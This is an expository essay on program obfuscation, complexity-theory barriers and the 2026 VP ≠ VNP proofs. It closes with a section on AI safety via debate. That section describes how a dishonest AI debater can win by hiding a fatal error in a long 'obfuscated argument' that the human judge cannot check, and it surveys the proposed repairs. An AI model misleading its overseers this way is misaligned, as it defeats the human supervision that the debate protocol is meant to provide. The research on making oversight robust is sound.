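|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ν(|P|)

where |P| is the length of the program and ν shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. If P prints a credit card number on input 0, O(P) will do so too. But if the number appears only in a comment in the code, nobody should be able to recover it.

To prove that no obfuscator can do this for all programs, Barak and colleagues chose two long random strings, a and b, and defined three programs:

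- C outputs b on input a, and a string of zeros on every other input.
- Z always outputs zeros.
- D takes a program's code as input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only run the programs can't tell C from Z. If the strings are 100 bits long, each guess at a has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. D doesn't help, because it outputs 0 for practically any program someone could write without knowing a and b. But someone who has the code of C and D can run D on C and get a 1, whereas D outputs 0 on Z. Obfuscation can't prevent this, since an obfuscated C still outputs b on input a and an obfuscated D still checks for it.

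The last step combines C and D into one program, with an extra input bit that selects which half to run. An attacker splits the obfuscated program in two and runs one half on the other. So the program reveals a secret when run on its own code, but not when run on any input an attacker could come up with without seeing that code.

The proof needs an extra step for circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits, because the obfuscated C may be too big for D to take as input. Barak and colleagues therefore added three functions to D: it supplies the bits of a in encrypted form, performs logical operations on encrypted bits, and reports whether a list of encrypted bits decrypts to b. The attacker can then run the obfuscated C gate by gate on the encrypted a. The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If efficient obfuscators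 existed, one-way functions would too, so the proof that efficient obfuscators don't exist needs no unproved assumption.

The theorem holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time and has to hide only a single bit. Barak and colleagues conceded that their counterexample was "somewhat contrived", but they constructed secure encryption and signature schemes whose keys anyone can extract from any program that encrypts or signs with them. They concluded that the virtual black box idea was "inherently flawed".

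One response was to keep the strong definition and restrict the programs. Ran Canetti and Hoeteck Wee, for example, obfuscated point functions, which accept only one input value, as a password check does. But in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai argued that this is unlikely to work for most programs of interest if the attacker may already have some related information.

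### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The weaker definition concerns pairs of programs. An indistinguishability obfuscator must satisfy the same requirements on function and size, but instead of being a virtual black box, it only has to ensure that

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ν(k)

for every efficient attacker A and any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function. For example, one circuit might calculate x(y + z) and the other xy + xz. After obfuscation, nobody can tell which formula the programmer used.

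The 2001 proof doesn't apply to this definition. The proof relies on an attacker distinguishing a program that contains C from one that contains Z. C and Z give different outputs on input a, and the new definition allows attackers to distinguish programs that behave differently.

It also seems to offer very little. In the email example, the definition protects the key if some equivalent program doesn't reveal it. But as Barak points out, an owner who knew of such a program could have used it in the first place.

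An indistinguishability obfuscator also looked hard to build. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One program could check this for any such number it is given, while another of the same size always answers yes. If the conjecture is true, the two programs compute the same function, so the obfuscator has to make their obfuscated versions look alike even if nobody has proved it. Barak recalls that the definition could easily have seemed the "worst of both worlds", hard to achieve and of no clear use.

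### As good as any other obfuscator

In 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum gave a better reason to want indistinguishability obfuscation. They called an obfuscation "best possible" if it reveals no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. They proved that this definition is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation for efficient obfuscators.

The 2007 revision of Barak and colleagues' paper contains a closely related proof that takes only a few lines. Let O be an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and O′ any other obfuscator, even a far better one that nobody has discovered yet. Padding a circuit C with useless gates until it is as big as O′(C) gives two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, so an attacker can't tell O(padded C) from O(O′(C)). Anything the attacker can learn from the first can therefore also be learned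 from the second. Anyone who has O′(C) can compute the second by applying O, so O hides whatever O′ hides.

This means that nobody with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator needs to look for a better one, except to gain speed. It doesn't establish how much the best possible obfuscation hides, and for the program made of C and D, even that obfuscation hides almost nothing.

The revision by Barak and colleagues also shows that indistinguishability obfuscation is incompatible with even a very weak form of software watermarking. Suppose a company hides a watermark in each copy of a program without changing what the program does. Marked and unmarked copies compute the same function, so running a copy through the obfuscator erases the mark.

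### The first candidate and the email problem

In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four colleagues published the first candidate for a general indistinguishability obfuscator. They built on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows people to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. This isn't enough on its own, because whoever runs an encrypted program gets an encrypted answer. Their construction uses a looser kind of encryption, called a multilinear map, that also lets anyone test whether two encrypted values are equal. That test reveals the program's output, but it also gives attackers information they can try to exploit.

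The construction was called a "candidate" because nobody had derived its security from a well-tested assumption. Gentry and two colleagues had introduced the multilinear maps in a 2012 paper that also described an attack showing that the maps failed some natural definitions of security. The construction was also far from practical. Barak reports that the only implementation he knew of turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes.

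Garg and colleagues also answered the objection about email. Each sender encrypts the message twice, under different keys, and attaches a proof that the two copies match. Because the copies match, a program that decrypts the first computes the same function as one that decrypts the second. So for each decryption key there is an equivalent program that doesn't contain it, and a security proof can swap one program for the other.

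### How to use a punctured program

Amit Sahai and Brent Waters turned this kind of swap into a general technique, also in 2013. One of their applications carries out Diffie and Hellman's idea of making a public-key system from an ordinary cipher. It needs two standard tools:

- A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random 128-bit seed into 256 bits that look random.
- A pseudorandom function F has a secret key K, and its outputs look random to anyone without K. For any input t, the owner can also make a "punctured" key that computes F everywhere except at t. Even to someone with the punctured key, the output at t looks random.

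The public key is an obfuscated program that contains K. To encrypt a message m, the sender runs this program on m and a random seed r. The program computes t = G(r) and outputs t together with m ⊕ F(K, t), where ⊕ flips each bit of m at the positions where F(K, t) has a 1. The owner recomputes F(K, t) and flips the same bits back.

Now suppose an attacker has the public key and an encrypted message (t\*, m ⊕ F(K, t\*)). The security proof makes a series of changes to what the attacker sees, none of which the attacker can detect:

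1. Replace t\* with a truly random 256-bit string. An attacker who noticed could tell the outputs of G from random strings.
2. G has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, out of 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the new t\* is almost certainly not one of them. The public program will therefore never compute F at t\*.
3. Replace K inside the program with the key punctured at t\*. The program still gives the same output on every input, so the obfuscator guarantees that the attacker can't see the difference.
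4. The attacker now has only a punctured key, so F(K, t\*) looks random. Replace it with a random string, which hides m completely.

Since the attacker can't detect any of the changes, the original message was hidden too.

This also answers Barak's question about why one wouldn't use the safer program in the first place. The punctured program is useful only inside the proof, because it protects only messages encrypted with t\*, a string that no real sender would produce.

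Cryptographers already had other public-key systems, but the same technique let them build things they had not known how to build, such as encryption that lets a sender plausibly claim to have sent a different message. Barak describes indistinguishability obfuscation as a "hub" that cryptographers can combine with one-way functions to build a great many other tools, though not everything a virtual black box would have provided.

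### Better assumptions, and the attacks of 2026

Attackers broke many of the early candidates. Then Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that a secure construction exists if four problems are hard. All four had been studied for other purposes:

| Assumption | What attackers must be unable to do |
|---|---|
| SXDH | Recognise certain hidden relations between points on special elliptic curves |
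| Learning with errors (LWE) | Solve linear equations when every equation contains a small random error |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) | Solve linear equations when a small share of them contain errors of any size |
| Simple pseudorandom generators | Tell a generator's output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed |

They later managed without LWE.

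Two algorithms published in 2026 are relevant to this list. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves some versions of LWE in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), where n is the number of unknowns. Akshima, Eike Kiltz and others in Bochum built on the October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to find a faster way to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. It takes time 2^O(b/(log b)^¼) for a curve over a b-bit prime field, according to kjfriedo in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

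Neither algorithm refutes the assumptions behind the 2020 theorem, although the word "subexponential" appears in those assumptions too. Jain and colleagues need the problems to resist attackers running in time 2^(n^ε), for some fixed ε above zero that can be very small. With a million unknowns and ε = ½, the exponent is 1,000. For Hu's algorithm it is about 380,000, ignoring constants, which makes the algorithm far too slow to violate the assumption. The Bochum algorithm is also too slow, and asymptotically faster attacks were already known for the special curves in SXDH.

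The elliptic curves are still the weakest part of the foundation. A large quantum computer would break SXDH. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies support a faster move to standards that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. If SXDH were broken, the 2020 theorem would remain true but would no longer be a reason to believe that obfuscators exist.

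No quantum-resistant replacement is ready yet. *A Decade in Cryptography Research* (lakshmic5, 2026) reports from a July workshop that there have been attacks on earlier assumptions proposed for quantum-resistant obfuscation. Yuval Ishai, one of the organisers, said there was "a fair level of confidence" that such obfuscation exists, but that nobody had yet derived it from "nice assumptions".

The existing constructions are also too slow to use. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) puts the running time of the most rigorous ones above λ¹⁰, where λ measures the level of security. At the usual minimum of λ = 100, that is more than 10²⁰. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he describes a much faster construction called diamond iO, which relies on less-tested assumptions and is still infeasible today.

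### What a careful reader could have known in 2001

Barak and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that their impossibility proof did not rule out the weaker definition. But an impossibility proof does not rule out most things, so this alone is a weak reason for optimism.

An indistinguishability obfuscator is easy to describe if computing time doesn't matter. Given a circuit, it searches through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of the same size therefore have the same obfuscation. A virtual black box, by contrast, is impossible even with unlimited computing time.

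If P equals NP, this search can be made fast. A proof that efficient indistinguishability obfuscators don't exist would therefore also prove that P doesn't equal NP, so another short, unconditional proof probably wouldn't rule out the weaker definition. Somebody might still have shown that such obfuscators can't coexist with one-way functions, which would have made them useless for cryptography. The 2007 revision describes the slow obfuscator as grounds for only "(very slight) hope".

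Whether the definition would be useful was much harder to see. In an undated essay about the 2001 paper, Barak writes that a new definition has to be weak enough to escape the counterexample and strong enough to provide meaningful security. Indistinguishability obfuscation clearly meets the first requirement. But in the same essay, Barak writes that nobody had yet found a good definition for obfuscators, although he had helped to propose this one.

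Even so, someone could have found the public-key application in 2001. Pseudorandom generators were standard, and a pseudorandom function that Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had published in the 1980s can be punctured. The function computes each output by following a path down a binary tree in which every seed generates the two seeds below it. To puncture the key at t, the owner gives out only the seeds that branch off the path to t, or 256 seeds for a 256-bit input. But nobody could have foreseen the construction in any detail, because LWE dates from 2005, the first plausible fully homomorphic encryption from 2009 and the multilinear maps from 2012.

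The same paper proposed another weaker definition, differing-inputs obfuscation, which is a useful check against hindsight. It requires that anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which the programs differ. This definition is as precise as the first weaker one and guarantees more, and the 2001 proof doesn't rule it out either. But in 2014 Garg, Gentry, Halevi and Daniel Wichs showed that its general form is impossible if a certain special-purpose obfuscator exists, which many cryptographers find plausible. So a precise definition that the known proof didn't rule out was a reason to investigate, but not to expect success. The easiest way to investigate would have been to assume that an obfuscator meeting the definition existed and ask what one could build with it.

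### When the weaker notion loses nothing

In machine learning theory, a weakened definition turned out to be equivalent to the original. Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning requires an algorithm that sees labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not, and with high probability finds a rule whose error rate is as low as required. The algorithm must do this for any distribution of examples. Michael Kearns and Valiant later considered "weak" learners, which only have to do slightly better than guessing, and asked whether anything that is weakly learnable is also strongly learnable.

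Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it is. His method, the first form of what is now known as boosting, runs the weak learner three times:

1. Train a rule on ordinary examples.
2. Train another on a mixture of examples chosen so that the first rule gets exactly half of them right. Guessing from the first rule is now useless, so the learner has to find something new.
3. Train a third on examples where the first two rules disagree, and let the majority decide.

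If each rule has an error rate of at most e, the majority has an error rate of at most 3e² − 2e³. Rules that are wrong 40% of the time give a majority that is wrong at most 35.2% of the time. Treating that majority as a single rule and repeating this brings the error down to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and then 0.24%. All six rounds together use 3⁶ = 729 weak rules.

Indistinguishability obfuscation can't be equivalent to a virtual black box in this way, because virtual black boxes don't exist. But both weakened definitions still require the guarantee to hold in every case. A weak learner must work for every distribution, including the odd mixtures that Schapire constructs, and an indistinguishability obfuscator must work for every pair of equivalent programs, including pairs in which one program is punctured and nobody would publish it. Each proof applies the weak guarantee to a case that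 comes up only inside the proof. Relaxing that requirement would have lost much more. Kearns and Valiant had already shown that if the examples always come from one fixed distribution, some things are weakly learnable but not strongly learnable.

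## Proofs that a method cannot work: circuit lower bounds and AI debate

The 2001 theorem on obfuscation showed that a goal was unattainable, whereas a barrier result rules out only some ways of reaching a goal. The best-known barriers concern whether P equals NP. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. One problem in NP is deciding whether some combination of inputs makes a logical formula true. Most complexity theorists expect P and NP to differ, and three barriers help explain why nobody has proved it.

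### Relativization

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of some fixed kind in one step. In their 1975 paper, Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes the classes P and NP equal when every program can consult it, and another that makes them different.

The first oracle solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With this oracle, programs in P can solve anything in PSPACE, and programs in NP can't solve anything more, because a computer with polynomial memory can simulate both the program and the oracle.

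The second oracle reports whether a given string of bits is on a secret list, and the problem is to determine whether the list contains any string of length n. Checking a proposed solution takes one query, but a program searching for one has time to query only a tiny share of the 2ⁿ possible strings. Baker, Gill and Solovay built the list so that every such program fails. For each program, they picked a new, large n and answered no to all its queries about strings of that length. If the program's output was yes, they put no strings of length n on the list. If it was no, they added one that the program hadn't queried.

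This technique is called diagonalization, and Turing had used it for the halting problem. Diagonalization usually runs programs as black boxes and then contradicts their output, so the argument still works if every program gets the same oracle. Complexity theorists say that such arguments "relativize". A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would also apply with the first oracle, where they are equal, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would apply with the second, where they differ. The barrier therefore rules out all relativizing proofs in either direction, without relying on any unproved assumption.

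The most famous result that doesn't relativize concerns interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time and access to random numbers questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. IP is the class of problems for which this works. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle relative to which, for some problems in NP, no interactive proof can establish that a solution doesn't exist. About a year later, Fortnow and three others found interactive proofs that can establish this for every problem in NP without an oracle, and Adi Shamir extended their method to show that IP equals PSPACE.

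Their method, arithmetization, replaces a logical formula with a polynomial. "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which gives the right answer when x and y are 0 or 1 but can also take other numbers. Adding up its values for all four combinations of 0 and 1 gives 3, the number of combinations that make the formula true. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 4, and that both sides do arithmetic modulo 101:

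1. The verifier asks for the sum over y as a function of x. The true function is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The prover has to send something that adds up to 4, such as 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, and asks the prover to justify the value 15. The true value is 8. The two functions agree only at x = 0, so the lie had a 1 in 101 chance of becoming true at this point.
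3. The prover now has to lie about the polynomial at x = 7 as a function of y. The verifier picks a random y, calculates the original polynomial at both random numbers and compares.

The verifier misses the lie with probability at most 2/101, and a larger modulus can make this probability as small as needed. A formula with n variables takes n rounds, even though the sum has 2ⁿ terms.

The proof stops relativizing at the last step. An oracle answers only questions made of 0s and 1s, so the verifier cannot find the oracle's value at x = 7.

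In light of this theorem, Fortnow's 1994 essay *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* reviewed how his colleagues had used and misused oracle results. He defended the results as a guide to which techniques a problem requires, but not as evidence about the answer. They still serve that purpose. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow describes a new oracle relative to which quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that have no interactive proof. Without the oracle, every problem they can solve efficiently has one, so any proof of this must use a non-relativizing technique. Together with another recent paper, this work also gives the first oracle that separates proofs with one prover from proofs with several, which answers a question from Fortnow's 1989 thesis.

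### Natural proofs

Another way to separate P from NP is to study circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Any polynomial-time program yields circuits of polynomial size, so a proof that some problem in NP needs larger circuits would show that P and NP differ.

In the early 1980s, researchers proved such a lower bound for circuits with a fixed number of layers. If such a circuit has polynomial size, there is always a way to fix most of its inputs that makes the output constant. The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s is odd, still depends on every input left free, so these circuits can't compute it.

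In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that this proof and most others like it have the same form. Each one identifies a property, here "never becomes constant when most inputs are fixed", that meets three conditions:

- Usefulness: no function with small circuits of the relevant type has the property.
- Constructivity: given the full table of a function's 2ⁿ outputs, a program can determine whether the function has the property in time polynomial in the length of the table.
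- Largeness: a function chosen at random has the property with a reasonable probability, at least 1 in 2^O(n).

Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural, and showed that natural proofs probably can't establish superpolynomial lower bounds for general circuits, because they would break the pseudorandom functions that cryptographers use in obfuscation. Anyone who knows the secret key can compute such a function with a small circuit, so the function lacks the property (usefulness). Truly random functions often have the property (largeness), and a program can test for it (constructivity). That program would then distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, which pseudorandom functions are designed to prevent.

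This barrier depends on the assumption that strong enough pseudorandom functions exist. Without it, natural proofs might still work. The test has to read a table of 2ⁿ outputs, so the functions must resist attackers with that much time. In terms of the key length k, they must resist attacks that take 2^(k^ε) steps for some ε above zero. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, and the October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't count against this, because ε can be very small.

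The theorem gives unusually specific guidance for new proofs, which must rely on a property that few functions have or one that is very hard to test for. Diagonalization relies on the first kind, because it constructs a single function designed so that no small circuit can compute it. But ordinary diagonalization relativizes, so it can't get past the relativization barrier without other techniques.

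### Algebrization

By the late 1990s, complexity theorists had combined diagonalization with arithmetization to prove circuit lower bounds, though only for classes much larger than NP. These proofs were neither relativizing nor natural. Since the combination still didn't resolve P versus NP, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson asked in 2008 whether there was a third barrier.

Aaronson and Wigderson let programs on one side of the comparison query both an oracle and a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on all strings of 0s and 1s. The verifier in the example could now ask for the value at x = 7, so the proof that IP equals PSPACE works again. They said that a result "algebrizes" if it survives this change, and found that nearly all the known non-relativizing results do. But they also constructed oracles and polynomials for which P equals NP, and others for which P and NP differ.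 Arithmetization therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, even in combination with relativizing techniques. Like the 1975 result, their result needs no unproved assumption.

A proof that avoids all three barriers has to use some property of computation beyond the fact that formulas extend to polynomials. Ryan Williams gave such a proof in 2010. He found an algorithm that analyses a restricted type of circuit slightly faster than trying every input, and used it in a diagonalization argument to show that these circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP. Extending the result to stronger circuits has been slow. A commenter on Computational Complexity (2026) complained in June that after almost 40 years nobody had a superpolynomial lower bound for an NP problem even against TC0, a class of shallow circuits whose gates can compute the majority of their inputs.

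### The separation of VP and VNP

Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of the question in 1979. The permanent of a matrix has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but the best known method for the permanent of an n × n matrix takes about 2ⁿ steps.

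Valiant considered algebraic circuits, which build polynomials using only addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomial-size circuits and whose degree and number of variables also grow polynomially. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over all combinations of 0 and 1 for some of their variables. These sums can have exponentially many terms. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in VNP, and over most number systems every other polynomial in VNP reduces to it, so VP and VNP differ if and only if the permanent needs circuits of superpolynomial size. (The exceptions are number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant and another polynomial has to take its place.)

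According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), the strongest lower bound proved before November 2026 for general algebraic circuits computing an explicit polynomial was of order t log t, where t is the number of variables. Researchers had proved much stronger bounds for circuits with a fixed number of layers. One superpolynomial bound for such circuits at first applied only to certain number systems, and Michael Forbes extended it to all of them in 2024, according to *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026). For general circuits computing the permanent of an n × n matrix, OpenAI published a bound in the summer of 2026 that was only slightly above n², the number of entries in the matrix.

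On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP differ, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. Each came with a computer-checked version. The bounds compare as follows, leaving out constant factors in the exponents:

| Result | Circuit size the n × n permanent requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | n² log log n |
| OpenAI, 23 November | n^((log n)^¼) |
| Anthropic, 23 November | n^((log n)^⅓) |
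| OpenAI, 24 November | n^(log n/(log log n)²) |

Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but barely. With base-2 logarithms, it doesn't pass n¹⁰ until n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. All of these bounds are still far below the 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes.

Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory for comparing the resources needed for many copies of a calculation. The proof splits into two cases, handling one by bounding the rank of a matrix and the other by diagonalization. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, finds the techniques in the two companies' papers similar. As he understands them, both proofs compress the calculation in a way that is far from obvious and then diagonalize.

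Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reaches the same separation by another route, using tools from the papers OpenAI released on 24 November. It considers polynomials built from k blocks of n variables each, with one variable from each block in every term. Zhou shows that for some of these polynomials, the number of arithmetic operations needed grows roughly like n raised to a power of at least √k, ignoring a constant factor in the exponent. If VP equalled VNP, one fixed power of the number of variables would be enough for every k, but √k grows without limit, so no fixed power is enough. Other researchers had previously pointed out how hard it was to prove any lower bound on this exponent that grew with k.

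### What the proofs mean for P and NP

The November result is a good test of expert opinion because complexity theorists had long treated VP versus VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP. Fortnow had predicted in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that nobody would settle P versus NP in his lifetime, with or without AI. After the November proofs, he still thought the question "far out of reach for man or machine".

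His reason is that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. An algebraic circuit for the permanent has to produce exactly the right polynomial, while a Boolean circuit can use any method that outputs the right bits, so a lower bound for algebraic circuits doesn't carry over to Boolean ones. Computational Complexity gives an example of the difference. Determining whether a two-layer Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in NP, but a randomised program can easily determine whether a polynomial-size algebraic circuit computes anything other than the zero polynomial by evaluating the circuit on random numbers. Even a Boolean version of VP ≠ VNP would be a weaker statement than the claim that NP problems need superpolynomial circuits.

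Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. But he didn't rule out that AI would soon prove P ≠ NP too. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports similar caution from two researchers interviewed by *New Scientist*. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond earlier techniques but said its range was still unclear, and Varun Kanade of Oxford expected P versus NP to need new mathematics.

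The new tools have already had some success with Boolean circuits. Zhou credits Daniel Weis with using a theorem from OpenAI's papers to show that some problem in P needs more than a constant number of gates per input bit. The bound is N(log N)^η gates for inputs of N bits, where η is a small positive constant. Three weeks earlier, two other researchers had published an explicit bound of about 4N. The new bound is progress, but separating P from NP this way would require one that exceeds every fixed power of N.

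### Algebraic versions of the barriers

The three barriers concern Boolean computation, so none of them formally applies to VP and VNP. In *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Lower Bounds for Algebraic Circuits*, Forbes, Shpilka and Volk (2018) worked out an algebraic counterpart to natural proofs. This counterpart concerns "equations", which are polynomials in the coefficients of other polynomials. For example, b² − 4ac is zero whenever ax² + bx + c is the square of a linear polynomial, so a quadratic for which b² − 4ac isn't zero can't be such a square. In the same way, one could show that the permanent is outside VP by finding an equation that is zero for every polynomial in VP but not for the permanent.

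Such a proof is algebraically natural if the equation itself has a small circuit. Largeness then holds automatically, since a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is non-zero at almost every point. Forbes and colleagues found that nearly all known lower-bound techniques fit this description, including those based on matrix rank.

Whether this is a barrier is much less clear than in the Boolean case. It would be one if VP contained a "succinct hitting set", a collection of easy polynomials such that no small equation is zero on all of them. These polynomials would serve the same purpose as pseudorandom functions. But cryptographers trust pseudorandom functions because decades of attacks have failed, and algebraic complexity has no equivalent record. Forbes and colleagues could offer evidence only from restricted types of circuit. There is also evidence against a barrier, since polynomials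 in VP with small coefficients have efficient equations. *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (2020) establishes a barrier from a more believable assumption, that the permanent needs circuits of exponential size. However, that barrier concerns proofs that a polynomial is outside VNP, and the November bounds are far too small to confirm the assumption.

Assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, Chatterjee and Tengse's *Lower Bounds from Succinct Hitting Sets* showed that if a particularly explicit kind of succinct hitting set exists, then either VP ≠ VNP or a strong lower bound holds for TC0. At the time, this suggested that proving the barrier would be at least as hard as achieving a major breakthrough. VP ≠ VNP is now a theorem, so the implication holds trivially and is no longer evidence that the barrier is hard to prove.

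The November proofs are consistent with the lesson of natural proofs. Rank arguments had failed against general circuits for decades, and both companies succeeded with proofs that end in a diagonalization. Aaronson thinks this step lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier, but he can't yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization. A commenter asked him whether such a barrier exists. Zhou's route is harder to classify. It assigns each calculation a "price" and shows that the prices of a small circuit's pieces add up to less than the price of the whole. A price is a measure of complexity, and natural proofs use measures of this sort. If someone could express these prices as small equations, that would show that the algebraic barrier doesn't exist, at least for bounds of this size.

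Geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni launched in 2001, was the most ambitious attempt to avoid all the barriers at once. The permanent and the determinant both have rich symmetries that a random polynomial lacks, so an argument based on them wouldn't have the largeness that the natural proofs barrier requires. Mulmuley and Sohoni asked how big a determinant has to be before the permanent can be obtained from it by changing variables and taking limits. If the permanent can be obtained from a determinant this way, every pattern of symmetry associated with the permanent must also be associated with that determinant. A pattern associated only with the permanent, called an occurrence obstruction, would therefore prove a lower bound on the determinant's size.

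In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that occurrence obstructions, which are patterns that occur for the permanent but not for the determinant, can't produce a superpolynomial bound. For an m × m permanent, no such pattern exists once the determinant has at least m²⁵ rows. Researchers in geometric complexity theory turned to multiplicity obstructions, which compare how many times each pattern occurs for the permanent and the determinant. The theorem doesn't rule these out, and they can succeed where occurrence obstructions fail, but counting how many times a pattern occurs is considerably harder than checking whether it occurs at all.

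The November proofs reached the programme's first target without using its methods. Aaronson notes that Anthropic's bound implies that an n × n permanent can only be written as a determinant of superpolynomial size. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and Fortnow said he couldn't tell what this means for the programme's future. Zhou's bound also covers circuits that only approximate a polynomial, which brings it close to the setting of Mulmuley and Sohoni, where limits are allowed. So the 2016 theorem gave researchers good reason to abandon one kind of obstruction, but the problem was solved without the kind they turned to instead.

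### Debate as an interactive proof

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied the idea of a weak verifier who questions a powerful prover to the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They suggested training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, and hoped that lying in such a debate would be harder than refuting a lie.

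"AI safety via debate" supported this with an analogy in which the judge is a polynomial-time program. If a single AI presents evidence for the judge to check, the judge can decide problems in NP. If two AIs take turns and play perfectly, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE. For example, a statement might begin "for every x there is a y such that for every z there is a w such that", followed by a formula. The AI defending the statement chooses y and w, its opponent chooses x and z, and the judge only has to check the formula for those four values. If the statement is true, the defender can always win, and if it is false, the opponent can.

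The fact that IP equals PSPACE does not show that a single AI would be enough here, because the judge is a person and the steps of the argument include questions like whether a summary is fair. In the theory, human judgement is best treated as an oracle, because nobody can write it as a formula, let alone extend it to a polynomial. The proof that IP equals PSPACE fails with an oracle. The argument for debate still works, because the two AIs can narrow their disagreement to a single question and ask the person. This is a rare case where relativization helps to choose between methods for a practical purpose.

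### Obfuscated arguments

The analogy assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take an exponential amount of computation. In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people with ordinary abilities debated. They had already fixed several faults in the rules. For example, dishonest debaters had been changing the meaning of their claims partway through, so Barnes and Christiano allowed cross-examination of a copy of the debater that didn't know what the debater had said after making the claim. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often make a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find.

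For example, suppose N is the product of two large secret primes and nobody can factor it. A fast test shows that N isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors up to √N into a million ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains one. Exactly one assertion is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which it is, and if the judge checks one range chosen at random, the lie survives 999,999 times in a million. (In this case the judge could run the fast test too, but for harder questions there may be no such shortcut.)

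A judge could require more than the opponent's failure to find an error before accepting a long argument. But then honest debaters would also lose whenever the true answer depends on a long argument. Debate would work only for questions where someone can check the whole argument, so it would lose most of its advantage over a single AI. Christiano later turned the search for such failures into a general research method.

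Barnes and Christiano's finding combines observations of human debates with an informal explanation. It isn't a theorem, and it leaves open whether different rules would solve the problem.

### Two repairs and their assumptions

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. They assume that the question can be answered by a step-by-step procedure that takes a feasible number of steps, T, and consults human judgement where necessary. One debater writes out the whole calculation. The other carries out the same procedure and can point to the first step where the two differ, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with T.

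Obfuscated arguments can't arise here, because both sides know which procedure to follow and the honest side can run it. Because people don't always give the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues added the condition that a small change in the probability of each human answer changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The debate takes more work as K grows.

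The assumption that such a procedure exists is strong. An AI may have learned to recognise a good molecule or a dangerous plan without being able to break its judgement into steps that a person would accept. The 2023 paper proves theorems and doesn't test how many important questions meet its condition.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, a version for questions without an agreed procedure. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each, not find the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

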